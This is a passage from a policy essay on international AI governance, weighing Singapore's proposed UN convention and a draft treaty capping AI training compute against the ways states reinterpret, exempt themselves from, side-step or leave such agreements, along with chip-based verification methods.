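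In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a broader agreement, a UN framework convention on AI safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). States would first agree on principles and institutions, much as they did on climate change, and could add detailed rules later. Balakrishnan called for rigorous testing before deployment and for ways to intervene when autonomous systems misbehave. He thought it was too late to halt development because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake.

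The proposal does not yet settle who would enforce the rules or whether one country would have to accept another's tests. Automatic recognition would give companies a new way to avoid strict tests by seeking approval in another country. If one member required six months of outside testing and another accepted a two-week internal check, a company could get approval in the second country and sell the model in both. A common minimum standard would help if someone checked that each country applied it.

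Some governments want binding duties. Days before Balakrishnan's speech, 22 leaders signed a call for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. The American and Chinese leaders did not sign, although most frontier developers are in their countries. Trump said in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a former Kenyan UN adviser says that persuading Washington to give the UN a larger role would be "an extremely uphill task".

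The existing texts, and Singapore's proposal, leave different routes open.

| Text | Reinterpretation | Self-judging exception | Side arrangement | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some room over outside testers and incidents during tests | None for companies, but the Act excludes purely military and security systems | Lenient enforcement for chosen companies | Keeping a model off the EU market |
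| Council of Europe convention | Wide room in "where appropriate" | Broad freedom on national security, and defence is excluded | Separate agreements that claim to fit its purpose | Moving work to a state outside the convention |
| Executive Order 14409 | Officials can change which models it covers | Unnecessary, since companies can decline | Separate terms for each company | Unnecessary |
| White House accord | Wide room over what counts as adequate control | Unnecessary | Separate understandings with the government | Unnecessary |
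| Shenzhen understanding | Very wide, without an agreed text | Each side can decide what is "major" | Nothing known to prevent one | Nothing known to prevent it |
| Singapore's proposal | Depends on the drafting | Depends on the drafting | Depends on the drafting | Likely if members must accept each other's tests |

### Preventing a duty from being created

A government can evade only a duty that already exists. The United States is not evading a treaty when it opposes global AI regulation, and a state that blocks consensus in Geneva is using a right it has under the procedure. The industry's objections to the 90-day review were not evasion either, because Trump had not yet signed anything. The pressure on Brussels is different because the laws are already in force. If that pressure changed how the Commission applied the laws without changing their text, the result could be evasion.

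Preventing a rule and evading one may leave the public equally exposed, but they need different remedies. A better definition of training compute can stop a company from miscounting, but it won't help if a government vetoes the treaty that contains it. Successful prevention also makes the record look better than it is, because a study of evasion will leave out cases where states refused to accept a rule. The small number of known evasions of AI testing duties is therefore weak evidence of how willing governments are to be bound.

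### Speed and enforcement

Supporters can point out that voluntary commitments adapt quickly. The American government had a framework to show companies about two months after Trump signed the order. By contrast, the AI Office had to wait two years after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Officials can also revise a classified test without asking a legislature as models improve. CPO Magazine (2026) quotes the argument that voluntary standards become stronger when customers, auditors and insurers start to expect them.

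A government can drop a voluntary scheme as quickly as it created it. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. In the worked game, a promise with no penalty deters nobody unless breaking it has some other consequence, such as lost contracts or a damaged reputation. A confidential framework makes reputational damage less likely, because customers and insurers cannot see who has broken it.

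The European record gives some support to binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered information about their incidents, but the AI Office reportedly found it insufficient and had the power to demand more. It used its powers within a month of getting them, so law is not always slow once it is in force. The EU also keeps some flexibility by setting out the duty in the AI Act and the detailed methods in a code of practice. But so far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It has not yet shown that it can find a dangerous model that the company's own tests missed, or that it would keep such a model off the market if the US government objected.

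## Draft AI treaties tested against the known routes

No treaty in force caps AI training, but researchers have drafted some that would. Comparing a draft with the known routes shows which gaps its wording would close, but not whether states would sign or obey it.

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a binding treaty of fifteen articles, led by the United States and China. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers could build it safely. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and leave many definitions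 to unwritten annexes.

| What the draft limits | Level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | The run needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | The draft forbids it |
| Any training run | 10^24 FLOP | The draft forbids it |
| Chips in one place or network | The power of 16 Nvidia H100s | The chips must sit in a declared, monitored facility |

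Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic but optimistic speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A small owner could therefore escape monitoring but would find it impractical to break the ban. A thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in 12 days.

The 10^24 cap is a hundredth of the cap in the hypothetical Compute Treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the lower cap. People could keep using those models, but developers could not retrain them on a large scale. Few treaties have required states to change their behavior this much.

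A technical body would run the system from day to day. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee it. The technical body could propose new limits and definitions, and its director could impose urgent changes for 30 days, but either council member could veto them. The council could also amend the treaty itself by consensus. Other parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

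### What counts as training

In the Compute Treaty, one party counted only pre-training towards the cap. Scaled down to fit the draft, its model would use 0.9 x 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 0.6 x 10^24 on later stages. The draft would count both, because its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The later stages would also use six times the separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on training after pre-training.

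A determined government could still argue that the two stages are separate runs, each below 10^24, even though they total 1.5 x 10^24. It could cite the commentary by Scher and colleagues as drafting history, since the commentary says the lower cap is meant for models that existed before the treaty, although the article itself covers newer ones too. The draft also does not say that compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by counting "cumulative" compute, and the draft could do the same.

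The approval procedure protects against convenient readings of the treaty better than the definition does. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it began, after the developer had given access to its code and data. A government with a convenient reading would therefore have to persuade its rival's inspector first. In the ABM and missile disputes, by contrast, the United States could simply announce its reading.

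Other clauses deal with evasion directly. Parties may not split up or reassign chips to get below the limit of 16, which is the kind of broad clause Buzas recommends. If an unauthorised model exceeds the limits, the draft presumes that its developer was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. The draft also specifies how to count operations at different numerical precisions, which would prevent a dispute like the one over the Black Shaheen's range.

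The rules on research leave states much more room to work around the limits. The draft restricts work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence but encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery. A project to design drugs may also produce better general training methods, and its government could describe it as either kind of research. A division of the technical body would interpret these categories, again subject to an American or Chinese veto.

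### Security and the use of force

The draft has no general security exception, so a government could not lawfully train a military model above the cap by declaring the model essential to its security. Military and intelligence data centres might receive fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring, but the technical body would arrange this, so the state could not exempt itself. Scher and colleagues admit that unequal inspections could look unfair.

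Article XII lets a party with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence take "Protective Actions" against a member or non-member, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The acting state would assess the evidence itself, and the council would review its decision afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

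The article requires the action to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the acting state must first try milder measures such as sanctions. It must also publish its reasons, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a regime. Other parties promise not to retaliate if it respects these limits. The drafters argue that states would act against such a threat anyway, and that stating the conditions openly would deter violators and reduce abuse. They may be right, but a government could still use a real AI project as a pretext for attacking a rival, much as Russia could use a real emergency to restrict Ukrainian trade.

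### Deals between the two leading members

An article of the Compute Treaty let two parties count only half the compute of their joint models. The draft has no such article, so Article 41 of the Vienna Convention would probably rule out a similar deal. The drafters could remove any doubt by prohibiting separate deals. They could also prohibit reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change part of it for itself.

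The United States and China would hardly need a side arrangement to exceed the training cap. The technical body could allow training above it for activities that its director considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, as long as neither council member objected. If the two governments supported a broad definition of medical technology, the treaty's own rules would permit the exemption. Like the India waiver, this exemption would be closer to amendment than to evasion, but far fewer governments would have to agree to it.

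The council also controls challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at 24 hours' notice. These require consensus, so either leading power could refuse an inspection on its own territory. The drafters modelled this clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

This is the draft's most serious gap, because the two states most able to cheat could block the inspections meant to catch them. The draft relies on other sources of information to compensate. Both states would keep using their own intelligence services, the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them, and whistleblowers would receive legal protection and asylum. But if one state caught the other cheating, it could respond only with the means it has now, from sanctions to force.

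### Moving the work abroad

The draft would make it harder to train a large model in a non-member state by controlling the supply of chips. Exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members would face a presumption of denial, and chip sales between members a presumption of approval. Non-members could still rent computing power inside member states, but inspectors would monitor those chips. Members also could not fund, host or supervise prohibited research, so the ban would cover a project whose staff, money and chips are in different countries.

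The supply of chips is unusually easy to control. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. But Taiwan could not easily join a treaty led by China. The drafters suggest strengthening the treaty with a side arrangement modelled on Taiwan's nuclear one. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

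Chips that have already left the supply chain are a bigger problem. The drafters estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. A non-member with only 1,000 could exceed the 10^24 cap in less than two weeks. Export controls could not recover those chips, which partly explains why the draft provides for force.

### Which checks could work now

The draft depends on inspectors finding the chips and learning what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed the available methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. One of the two researchers also helped write the draft, so the survey is not an independent check on it.

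| Method | What it could establish | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| A register of chips, with inspectors to count them | Where declared chips are | Within a year |
| Satellite images | Where someone is building data centres or chip factories | Within a year |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances | Whether chips leave a site | Within two years |
| Slow connections between small groups of chips | That a site cannot efficiently carry out a large training run | Soon, with minor changes to existing equipment |
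| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | In two to four years |
| A secure processor fitted beside each chip | What the chip is doing | After up to two years of development, plus time to fit it |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | Whether a developer described its work truthfully | Once both sides have a data centre they trust |

The methods that could work soonest mostly require governments to let foreigners into their data centres. Technical methods would need less access, but most would take years to develop. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for the missing technology if governments want an agreement badly enough. One such substitute might involve slowing the connections that chips use to exchange data. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions in text does, so a site with slow connections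 could keep running a chatbot but not train its successor. The restriction might also prevent some harmless uses, such as generating video.

The survey assumes a state that spends billions of dollars on a secret AI project and possibly billions more on defeating the checks. A good system should therefore make cheating at least a hundred times slower or more expensive. By that standard, the 12-day run on 1,000 H100s should take more than three years. Weaker checks could still help, especially in combination.

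These estimates date from November 2024. A year later, Scher and colleagues said they knew of no significant progress on controls built into chips, and they still expected robust ones to take two to five years. Their draft treaty would therefore require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately monitor. The rule is clear, but a government would have to shut down valuable data centres because the monitoring technology was not ready.

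Better monitoring could raise the chance of punishment for a secret breach above the worked game's threshold of 11 per cent a year, but only if the other states were willing to act on what they found.

### How the treaty would end

The draft treaty would last indefinitely. Any party could withdraw by invoking the same self-judging test as in the NPT and the ABM Treaty. The withdrawing party would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable under supervision its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

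These terms address the main weakness of earlier exit clauses, which let a state leave with everything it had built as a member. But they would be hardest to enforce against the states that matter most. It is hard to imagine the United States dismantling its AI industry in front of Chinese inspectors before leaving. The drafters acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They mention stronger options, including switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the text.

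A treaty can also end because it has achieved its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for provisions for this in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them states conditions for ending the whole treaty, and they mainly explain how a single state can leave. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the limits, such as an expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, but in their commentary, not in the articles.

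Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out when states could safely relax the cap. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A fixed date is easy to verify, but Finke warns that developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend the five years preparing for a race.

Finke also recommends a much shorter notice period of four months, based on how quickly a data centre can be built. If a country outside the agreement that had been far behind obtained enough chips to train a model at the cap and began building a data centre for them, members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. A four-month notice period falls at the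 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, so most of them require longer notice.

The calculation depends on the size of the cap. Finke assumes a cap that would take a large American data centre to reach. Under the draft's much lower cap, an outsider would need only about 1,000 H100s and a far smaller building. Finke acknowledges that smaller sites would take less time to build, so by his reasoning even four months' notice could be too long. He also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's progress. If the draft's chip controls worked, members would have more warning and could accept longer notice.

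Finke suggests that an outsider's progress might also count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. That seems doubtful here. The draft discusses at length what to do about non-members that try to build superintelligence, so its parties could hardly call such progress unforeseen.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

The draft borrows heavily from nuclear agreements, including for its preamble, inspections and exit clause. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that software is hard to detect. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and its progress is fast and hard to predict.

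Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weaker reason to copy nuclear clauses, since a borrowed inspection rule works only if inspectors can find what it covers. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show their mechanisms are feasible, not that they would be effective, and they defend the mechanisms mainly with facts about AI, such as the concentrated supply of chips. The comparison is therefore fairly strong for chips, which inspectors can count, and weak for research.

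Nuclear history also suggests that a state may reject limits it considers unfair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other. The AI draft avoids part of that problem by giving China the same veto as the United States. But a freeze would leave each country with the models it already had, and Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Either country might object to that, China because the gap would remain and the United States because it would lose the chance to widen it.

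### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

A cap on compute also limits capability less as developers find more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would produce a model that takes 2.7 x 10^25 FLOP today. A single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress.

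Lowering the limits as fast as training techniques improve would soon become impractical. The limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after a year and to fewer than two after two years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The drafters consider such monitoring wrong in principle and perhaps impossible, so they want to slow the progress by restricting research and allowing only approved techniques in larger training runs. The technical body would test new models and adjust the limits if progress continued anyway.

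This makes the treaty depend on its vaguest rules. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview those people and track where they work. But millions of others have basic AI skills, and the drafters accept that a few researchers using ordinary hardware might escape notice. They also warn that if a model can already do much of the work of AI research, limiting training is not enough and governments would have to monitor how people use the model. They did not think the models of August 2025 were clearly capable of that, but every newer model needs to be assessed again.

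### Would major powers join?

A treaty this strict could deter the states it most needs from joining. Finke argues that governments will want a way out because their views of AI may change quickly, and that a treaty that leaves them too little freedom is more likely to be broken. He assumes that great powers would obey mainly to protect their reputations. If so, they would have good reason to evade the treaty through a plausible legal argument instead of breaching it secretly, because a secret breach may come out and do more damage to their reputations.

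A looser treaty might attract more members but bind them less. With Finke's four-month exit, a government could keep planning its next large model and leave shortly before training it. The draft's 12-month exit and its duty to disable chips would make that much harder, but they would also give a cautious government more reason not to sign.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their terms. They think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, since even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should justify a halt. Leaders who believed that would also have less reason to cheat, because a secret project could kill their own citizens too. The draft would therefore work best among governments that already shared these fears. A government that joined under pressure, or later changed its mind, would have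 much more reason to use the gaps in the treaty.

The drafters also propose a gradual route, in which the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited disclosures. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and notify each other before large training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate binding limits. Governments could start the early stages sooner and learn how to verify each other's claims, but those stages would consist mostly of political commitments. A government that stopped after the second stage could still claim to be working towards the treaty.
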